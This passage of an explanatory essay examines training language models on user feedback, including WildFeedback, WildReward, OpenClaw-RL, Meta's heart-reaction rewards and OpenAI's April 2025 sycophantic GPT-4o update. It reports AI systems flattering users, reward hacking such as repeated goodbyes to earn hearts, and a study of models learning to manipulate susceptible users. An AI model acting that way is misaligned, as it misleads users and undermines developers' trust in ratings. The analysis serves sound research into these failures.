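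The constants are also enormous. One of the paper's tests has 100 artificial pairs, each described by 15 numbers. At 95% confidence, the formula gives more than six million labels for the warm-up alone. Zhao and Jun ran the test with a practical version that had a warm-up of 75. The theorem is useful for showing what makes a problem hard, but not for setting a labeling budget.

Their simpler greedy rule is more practical. It labels the pair with the largest value of

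remaining uncertainty = width of the plausible range on either side of the estimate − size of the estimated lead

If 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a lead of 1 and the other has a lead of 0.1, a G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The G-optimal rule needs more because it keeps labelling all the pairs until it has settled the hardest one.

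On Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. On the artificial pairs, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It used its labels on 40 difficult pairs that all differed in the same way, so the model learned little about the rest. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better preference model of this kind improves the final policy, and Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that the two are only weakly related.

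### Choosing from live traffic

Researchers usually start with a fixed set of prompts and judges that answer immediately. One difference with live traffic is that a log normally contains only one reply to each message. Airbnb's support desk gets a pair by drafting two replies, but most products would have to generate the second one later, and the developer can learn nothing about that reply from the reaction of a user who never saw it. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that Bradley–Terry regression can also use comparisons between replies to different prompts. A team could then use logged replies as they are, but a labeller would struggle to say whether a good refund answer is better than a good recipe.

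Generating many candidate replies for every conversation takes a lot of compute. To choose 100,000 conversations from a million with infomax, a team would need to generate 16 million new replies. Shortlisting conversations first would take less compute, but there is little evidence on how to do it. Asghari and colleagues chose between replies to prompts they already had, as did Melikidze and colleagues, and both teams list choosing prompts as future work. Oh and colleagues selected prompts and saw no consistent gain.

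Human labels also come back late. Asghari and colleagues used 20,000 labels in about 300 updates, one per batch of 64. If reviewers took a day to label each batch, the process would last ten months, and Meta's preference models lost most of their accuracy on new traffic within one month. Larger batches are faster but can contain many near-duplicates. Suppose an airline strike makes 2,000 guests ask the same new question on one day, and the ensemble's predictions disagree on all of those conversations. A rule that takes the 1,000 most uncertain conversations could then fill the whole batch with that one question.

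Zhao and Jun labelled in batches of 50 to allow for late labels. D-optimal design can also reduce duplication within a batch, because it can update its matrix after each choice without waiting for the label. In the example of tone and accuracy, the first new accuracy pair doubles the determinant, the next raises it by half and the one after by a third, so pairs on other questions soon increase it more. A blunter solution is a diversity quota, which groups similar conversations and limits each group to, say, 2% of the batch. Meta's 3% limit on any one character works the same way.

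Conversations selected by an active rule are not a representative sample of all users' conversations. Suppose 90% of conversations are routine and 10% are disputes, and users would approve of 95% of the routine replies and 60% of the dispute replies. Overall approval is then 91.5%. If an active rule fills half of a 1,000-label batch with disputes, approval in the batch is 77.5%, and the team might wrongly conclude that the product has got worse.

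Importance weights correct this by counting each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Here each routine label counts 1.8 times and each dispute label 0.2 times, which brings the average back to 91.5%. By a common rule of thumb, though, the 1,000 weighted labels give an estimate only about as precise as 610 random ones would. Weighting also requires every conversation to have some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain thousand gives the others no chance, so weighting can't correct for their absence. Choosing, say, a tenth of the batch at random solves that.

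It is harder to decide whether to use the weights in training as well. Choosing pairs by their content biases a preference model only because the model can't match human judgement everywhere, so it fits best where the labels are concentrated. A team might accept a worse fit on routine questions to get disputes right, but it should check how much worse the fit is.

That requires a random audit sample, a set of conversations drawn at random each round, labelled with the same care and kept out of training. With 2,000 conversations, one from each user, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The sample also has an 86% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand.

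The audit's main advantage is that it can find errors the preference model makes with high confidence. Meta's preference model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. If every member of an ensemble had the same bias, their predictions would agree, and infomax would skip the conversations that needed correcting. At eight dollars each, 2,000 audit labels would cost about $16,000 a round. I'd pay for those before any active rule, because without them a team can't tell whether the rule is working.

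### Replies the model never writes

All these rules choose from the available candidates. When the policy generates those candidates, labels can show which of its replies people prefer, but not whether they would have preferred a reply it didn't generate. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model can use human feedback only on the responses it generates.

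Dwaracherla and colleagues are optimistic about this limit. They argue that judging is easier than writing, so if a model produces millions of ideas and one is ingenious, enough feedback can pick it out, even if no rater would have thought of it. This works only if the model produces the idea. If one reply in a hundred takes a certain approach, a set of 16 candidates has a 15% chance of including it. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is 0.16%. When Asghari and colleagues' policy wrote candidates, it chose each next word or part of a word from its five most likely options, so it could never write a reply that needed a less likely one, however many candidates it wrote.

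Reinforcement learning can make this worse over repeated rounds, because it tends to make a policy's replies more alike. A disagreement rule then picks the most informative pair from a less and less varied set. Its measured uncertainty may fall almost to zero, which looks like success, even if every candidate reply leaves out the rule on who pays for the guest's hotel.

Replies that the policy doesn't produce have to come from elsewhere. Other models can supply some, such as the 30 used by Melikidze and colleagues, though models trained on similar text may all omit the same thing. People can also help fill the gaps. For example, Airbnb's agents identify missing policies, and Meta's annotators rewrite bad replies.

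## Taking preference labels from what users say next

A user's next message can also describe the reply that the policy should have written. Suppose a guest asks a travel company's chatbot who will pay for a hotel after a late cancellation, and the chatbot suggests contacting the host. The guest writes back that the host has already cancelled and asks again who pays. This message shows that the reply failed and that a better one would say who pays, even though nobody asked the guest for a rating.

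Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turn such messages into preference pairs. In the guest's case, their method would work like this:

1. A language model reads the conversation and marks the guest's second message as a complaint.
2. The model summarises what the guest wants, which is a direct answer about who pays.
3. The guest's original question becomes the prompt, and the chatbot's original reply becomes the rejected reply.
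4. A language model answers the original question again, with the summary as an extra instruction. This answer becomes the preferred reply.

The prompt contains neither the complaint nor the summary, so the policy learns to answer directly without being told to. But the guest only rejected the first reply and never saw the new one, so the pair labels the new reply as better even if it names the wrong payer.

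Shi and colleagues applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their logs. GPT-4 searched 148,715 conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and the method produced 20,281 pairs.

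In one version of the dataset, GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies. In the other, the small model in training wrote both replies, once with the summary and once without, which keeps the data on-policy. The small models followed the summaries less well. When GPT-4 judged the pairs using the user's wishes as a checklist, it chose the preferred reply only about half the time if a small model had written it, and over 70% of the time if GPT-4 had. Shi and colleagues dropped the small models' failed pairs but kept all of GPT-4's, so in more than a quarter of GPT-4's pairs the preferred reply may be no better than the other.

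### Scoring a reply by the reaction to it

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, do without the second reply and train a preference model directly on users' reactions. An open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorts each reaction in WildChat into one of four levels: explicit rejection (1), error correction (2), positive engagement (3) or explicit satisfaction (4). The researchers discard neutral reactions. The preference model then learns to predict how likely the reaction is to exceed each level, and adds up the probabilities:

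score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. This score estimates the expected level of the reaction and can be compared across conversations, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. On 948 held-out WildChat replies, it separated well-received from badly received replies much better than conventional preference models did. However, the test favoured it because the same process produced the training and test labels.

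Users seldom react clearly to a reply. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. To find more approval, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral reactions as positive because the same user had praised a nearby reply on the same topic. They checked 20 examples, and 90% supported the relabelling. The final dataset has 186,000 examples.

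Users often object when a chatbot rightly declines a request, and a preference model trained on those objections learns to penalise refusing. Gpt-oss-120b found and corrected 572 labels based on such objections, about 0.3% of the data. With the correction, the smaller of the two preference models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without it. Peng and colleagues present this as a success, but the correction also introduced a milder fault. The model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful reply should win, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

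On standard benchmarks, the larger model was best at choosing the correct reply when the wrong one had the more attractive style (69.7%, against 62.8% for the best conventional model). It was slightly worse than the best conventional models at predicting which of two replies people prefer.

### One user's wish or everyone's?

A complaint sometimes adds a requirement that the original request didn't contain. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained on a preference pair made from this complaint learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. The researchers used a language model to sort real complaints, and it labeled only 47.9% as ones that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question.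 A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped the other complaints, but a team at Meta keeps them and links them to the user who made them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model condenses each user's past conversations into a short description, called a persona. Training puts the persona in the prompt, so the policy can learn to give statistics to a user who likes them without giving them to everybody. Tastes differ enough to justify this. Among 5,000 WildChat users, about half preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so a preference model with a single scale would have to favor the more common taste.

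Jin and colleagues' approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), comes in two forms. In user-guided rewriting, which works much like WildFeedback, the model revises a poor reply in response to the user's complaint. In user-based scoring, which doesn't require a complaint, the model writes 64 replies to a request, a preference model scores them taking the user's persona into account, and the best and worst become a preference pair.

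To avoid training Meta's Llama model on ChatGPT's writing, the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones generated by Llama. Llama had the surrounding conversation as context, so its replies should roughly fit, but the reply marked as rejected in training is not the one the user complained about.

### Training an agent while people use it

WildFeedback, WildReward and RLHI use old logs. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead updates an agent during use. The agent, OpenClaw, carries out tasks on its user's computer. After each action, a judge model reads the user's next message or the tool's output and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the score. For example, a passing software test counts in the agent's favour and an error message counts against it.

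The judge also looks for a usable correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the prompt and measures how the policy's probability for each word of the reply changes. If the policy gave the word "open" a 10% chance and the hint raises this to 20%, training pushes the probability of that word up by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ 0.69. The system caps this number at 1 because a badly worded hint could otherwise cause too large a change. Hints are more specific than scores because they show which words to change, not just that the whole reply was poor. Scores are available far more often, since most messages contain no correction.

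Wang, Chen and colleagues tested personal use with three simulated users, all played by another language model. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The researchers counted the sessions before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, combining scores and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, about the same as the 15.1 for Mem0, which stores notes about the user without changing the model's weights.

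The users' wishes were also unusually easy to learn. The test treated grading as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a comment as warm if it contained phrases like "well done!". The simulated student asked for a revision every time a reply broke the rule, which real users don't do. Because the system updates the weights after every 16 samples, developers would also have little chance to test each version before people use it.

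Tool outputs are a more reliable source of labels than users' replies, which politeness can distort. In benchmark tasks, adding the judge's step-by-step scores to the usual reward for the final result raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25 on problems that require calling tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involve operating a screen.

### Learning from the user's own corrections

A user who edits the output supplies the better version directly. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such edits in *Echo* to retrain the code-completion model in CodeBuddy, a Tencent product with over 10,000 daily users inside Tencent Cloud. When the model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, then takes whatever code is now between the two recorded parts as the right answer.

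The programmer may have written far more than one suggestion should contain, so a language model cuts the text down to the piece needed at that moment. A second check removes faulty code, passwords and ambiguous cases. Some examples have an empty answer, which teaches the model when to make no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, one empty answer for every ten others worked best, and a higher proportion made the model make suggestions too rarely.

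Echo trains its policy to imitate the final code, so it uses no preference model or rejected replies. Cursor also uses kept edits as a training signal for its coding agent.

Unlike the other methods here, Echo has results from real users at work. Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside customers it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. Acceptance can rise because a model makes fewer and safer suggestions, but the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent. This suggests that the model did improve, though by less than the acceptance rate implies. The internal figures compare successive months rather than randomly assigned groups, so changes in the programmers' work could explain part of the rise.

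Kept code is not always good. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that programmers sometimes leave a quick workaround in place. And when someone accepts a suggestion unchanged, the system records the model's own output as the right answer. Because the model supplies more than a third of the code, later versions may be learning partly from the output of earlier ones.

### How much the users' words add

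Comparing a retrained model with its starting point credits user feedback with the effects of everything that changed, including the extra training on well-written replies. A fairer comparison is with a model that had similar training but no user feedback. The rows below use different tests, so their results can't be compared with each other.

| Experiment | Starting model | Trained without the users' feedback | Trained with it | Test |
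|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 | 15.4 | 30.5 | 32.4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewriting | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 | WildChat conversations, judged by OpenAI's o3 |
| Jin and colleagues, scoring with personas | 32.5 | 47.9 | 51.3 | The same |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 | Average of six benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 | WildBench, judged by GPT-4 |

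In the first four rows, most or about half of the gain needed no user feedback. In Meta's rewriting experiment, the model improved by 13.8 points when it tried again from scratch, and the complaint added another 5.7. Ten people who compared replies for Meta preferred the two retrained models to the starting model 73% to 74% of the time, but they did not compare either one with the version trained without complaints.

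Shi and colleagues compared their models with a control trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better reply. They say their models consistently beat the control, but one version of Qwen 2 was slightly behind it on two of the four measures. Their models' advantage was clearest on 540 held-out cases in which real users had complained. GPT-4 preferred the WildFeedback version of Llama 3 50.8% of the time when given the user's wishes as a checklist and 45.5% without it, against 38.8% for the UltraFeedback version. GPT-4 had also found the complaints, summarised the wishes and written the preferred replies, so any quirk in how it read the conversations could have helped the WildFeedback models at every stage.

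Liu and colleagues found that using complaints to write training replies could make a model worse. They took WildChat replies that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either after seeing the complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the new replies. Mistral scored almost 20 points lower on WildBench, a set of long and detailed requests, when trained on the replies written using complaints. On MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, using complaints led to a higher score (6.3 out of 10, compared with 5.8).

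They suggest that users already say clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. The vegan recipe shows how this could happen. If about half of all complaints concern only the person who made them, training on every complaint will often teach the model to add things nobody requested.

A reaction can also depend on the request as much as on the reply. In logs from Chatbot Arena, where visitors try out and compare models, Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by complaints were of slightly lower quality than random ones. Prompts followed by praise were even worse, because many came from people trying to get past a model's safety training, who praised it when it complied. In WildChat, complaints showed no such pattern and praise tended to follow good prompts. The problem therefore varies with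 the audience, and it is more serious for a method like WildReward's, which scores each reply on its own, than for preference pairs, in which both replies answer the same prompt.

Meta's results depended heavily on filtering. User-guided rewriting gained 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. Meta used an existing preference model to remove low-quality examples and any rewrite that scored below the original.

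Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason to distrust that veto. They had two models revise 1,000 real replies, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie.

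Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with planted errors. For example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Even then, the judge chose Gemini 3 Flash's corrected version only 54.6% of the time. Their explanation is that a model tends to overlook the same errors when judging that it fails to fix when writing. A filter like Meta's could therefore throw out the corrections that are most useful because only the user knew about the mistake.

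The results for real complaints are less secure than those for planted errors. A language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 for real complaints, compared with 0.81 for planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison also favours the revisions made with the complaint, because the model judged both revisions against a complaint that only one writer had read. The experiment involved no training, so it gives no reason to discount Mistral's 20-point fall. There is a strong case for using a complaint to repair the reply it concerns, but still only a weak one for using it to train a model for everyone.

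### When another model reads the feedback

A language model labels these conversations instead of a human annotator, and its mistakes become labels. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against 108 conversations in which they had labelled every follow-up by hand. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. If 500 of 1,000 follow-ups contained feedback, it would find 180 and wrongly flag about 115 others. The larger model that Shi and colleagues used did better. Its agreement with human annotators, on the same 0-to-1 scale, was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which the preference pairs mostly depend on.

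The number of follow-ups labeled as failures also depends on the instructions given to the reader. Peng and colleagues' reader classed 17% of WildChat follow-ups as negative. Jin and colleagues' reader classed 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups, as new attempts with feedback, because their category included added detail and clarification. A guest who adds the date of the cancellation might be correcting the chatbot or continuing the conversation. Treating such messages as corrections can double the number of supposed failures in the training data.

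Random misreadings of follow-ups mostly weaken the training signal, but a consistent misreading teaches the preference model something false. If the model that labels follow-ups takes sarcastic thanks literally, the preference model will learn to reward replies that provoke sarcasm. A test set labelled by the same model would contain the same error and so wouldn't reveal it. People should therefore label a random sample of follow-ups by hand, including those the model called neutral. Even they will have to guess what some users meant, and users who politely thank a chatbot for unhelpful replies can bias the retraining over many rounds.

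### Users who leave no label

WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, so about 39% of replies are the last in their conversation and have no follow-up to read. Some users stop because they got what they needed and others because they gave up, and the log looks the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues also found that users are about twice as likely to comment when they are dissatisfied, so the researchers' pairs mostly represent people who complain. Meta's automated test can't show how the new model would suit quieter users either, because it used 100 people who each had at least ten conversations and gave plenty of feedback.

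Spreading the data over more people helps a little. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users gave a better preference model. But people who never comment are still missing from the data, and weighting can't make up for their absence.

Errors that users don't notice are harder to deal with, because such errors can produce favourable labels. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the guest that the company will pay for any hotel, and the guest asks how to claim. Under WildReward's labelling rules, that question would probably count as positive engagement. The guest discovers the mistake weeks later, when the company rejects the claim, and may complain in a different conversation or not at all.

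Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are wrong, 30 of them obviously and 70 convincingly, and that users complain about half of the obvious errors and none of the convincing ones. A developer who counts complaints will find 15 and estimate an error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 10%. If retraining removes every obvious error, complaints fall to zero while 7% of replies are still wrong. Retraining that only made the obvious errors more convincing could reduce complaints just as much. To distinguish fewer errors from better-hidden ones, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user noticing, such as a failed software test or a reviewer who checks the facts in randomly chosen conversations.

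## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: thumbs-up data as a reward

Users can't complain about an error they don't notice, and flattery can be even harder to catch because they may notice it and approve. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised people and agreed with them far too readily. The company withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

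According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest fix. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

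That example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly criticised "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

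### How a second reward can tip the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each reward determines what the policy learns. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

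An invented example shows how that could happen. Someone shows ChatGPT a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The letter leaves out a qualification that the advertisement requires. An accurate reply points this out, and a flattering one calls the letter outstanding. The primary reward gives the accurate reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The developer combines the two:

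combined reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

The last column below is calculated from the optimal solution for training with a KL penalty, assuming β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes the two replies equally often.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Accurate reply | Flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 23% |
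| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 65% |

The flattering reply scores higher than the accurate one once w, the weight on the thumbs reward, passes one third. At a weight of 0.2, the accurate reply still scores higher, but the thumbs reward already makes the policy give flattering replies more than four times as often as before.

Changes that look harmless when tested separately can reverse the ranking when combined, so a team could approve each one and miss the problem. Suppose another change to training raises the flattering reply's primary score from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the thumbs reward, the accurate reply still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70. With a thumbs weight of 0.2, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.70.

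OpenAI's explanation was of this second kind. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company called its assessment early and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed.

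The thumbs-up data was probably not the whole cause. The March version was already too flattering. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two replies. The system prompt may have contributed as well. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and to have found different wording after the rollback.

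Even a preference model trained on paid annotators' choices can reward flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which such models often scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a more accurate one. The thumbs reward most likely strengthened GPT-4o's existing tendency to flatter.

### Meta's hearts at three different weights

Meta has published a comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions.

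The researchers trained their heart predictor, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, on a million replies from Meta AI's logs, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Hearts are rare, so they included enough to make up a tenth of the training examples. They combined the predictor with a helpfulness preference model, weighted at 0.7, and a safety model, weighted at 0.3. Each of the three models scored replies to its own set of prompts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

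| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The moderate version's true relative gain could be from under 1% to almost 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when many came from the same people.

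The researchers describe the aggressive version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. If the helpfulness model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

The model's replies changed mostly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

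The policy also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people often leave one when they are finished. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. The moderate version's use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues' judgement that the moderate version showed no visible reward hacking therefore seems generous. Nie and colleagues' thumbs-up predictor had a similar bias against questions.

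Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high enough, instead of adding the scores together. In the job-letter example, a minimum primary score of 0.6 would mean the flattering reply gets no credit for its thumbs. But the rule works only if the primary reward gives flattering replies low scores. If another change raises that reply's primary score to 0.7, the reply will get credit for its thumbs.

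### The case for using hearts and thumbs

Hearts from users are cheap to collect. A million contractor ratings of ChatGPT conversations would cost over $8 million at the assumed $8.30 each, whereas Meta's users gave hearts without being asked. Few messages receive a heart, but a popular chatbot sends enough messages to collect large numbers of them. Hearts also come from the people the product is meant to serve rather than from annotators following a company's guidelines.

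The lack of preference pairs is a fairly small handicap. Han and colleagues took Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair, labelled good or bad. A preference model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed with more data.

Predicted hearts can also help a developer judge a model before release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the predictor. For the two versions that had, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts in live tests rose by 9.7% and 28%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the predictor began to overstate improvements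 once it became a training target.

The main weakness of the hearts predictor was that it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals. OpenAI seems to have had a similar experience. A Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes prerelease versions of GPT-4o that had trained heavily on user signals and showed little improvement in internal tests of science and reasoning. User approval is therefore a reasonable guide to tone if it has a low weight and other rewards protect accuracy. A sharp fall in hearts or a rise in thumbs-down ratings is also a useful warning, since it usually means that something has gone wrong.

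### Why OpenAI's tests let the update through

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran offline tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and a small A/B test. The offline results generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, rather than with flattery of ordinary users, such as praise for a weak letter.

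No launch test measured sycophancy, which is surprising because OpenAI had published rules telling its models to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was developing a sycophancy test, and that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back each day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

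Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, staff had identified the problem and OpenAI released the model anyway, so the lack of a measurement was not the only failure.

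A better-run A/B test would not have helped if it still counted approval. Suppose one in five users asks for an opinion of their own work, and the honest answer is disappointing. Of these users, 40% approve of an honest reply and 80% approve of a flattering one. Of the other users, 70% approve whichever version they get. Replacing the honest version with the flattering one raises overall approval from 64% to 72%. Testing ten times as many people would only make the company more certain that users approve of the flattering version more often.

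OpenAI's A/B test failed to catch the bad update because it used thumbs as a measure, and thumbs had also been a reward in training. A policy that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Meta had trained version 12 mainly on annotators' comparisons and then measured what users did, so its A/B test was a fairly independent check and caught a bad update. Han and colleagues' live test had the same limitation as OpenAI's. If hearts had been the only criterion, Meta would have chosen the version that kept saying goodbye.

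Flattery can also bring people back, so counting return visits does not solve the problem. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people exposed to sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right, less willing to apologise, and more likely to say they would use the AI again. Frequent users are not necessarily better off either. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

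Averages can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that models trained on simulated user feedback reliably learned to manipulate susceptible users.

Users did catch the fault, complaining within a couple of days of the release, and OpenAI acted partly on their feedback. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority, while most people remained as pleased as those in the A/B test. Or flattery may be easier to recognise in other people's conversations. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, but the praise looks absurd once hundreds of people post similar replies to terrible ideas. A developer could make a similar comparison before a release without relying on anyone's approval. They could submit the same letter twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether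 the model's assessment changes.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose between personalities and look for more democratic ways to set ChatGPT's default behaviour. The second post was more specific about releases:

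- Problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through is in its testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, included a sycophancy test on prompts resembling real traffic. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did not give a score that would block a release, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would stop a release or only be recorded.

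To get this improvement, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as another reward in training. In the job-letter example, this would lower the flattering reply's total reward and could restore the original ranking. But a policy can exploit this reward too. If the grader recognises gushing praise but not a missing criticism, training could produce a calm reply that gets a better sycophancy score but still doesn't mention the missing qualification, so the applicant would still send a bad letter. OpenAI's contractors now mark down sycophancy when they rate conversations, which provides a partial human check.

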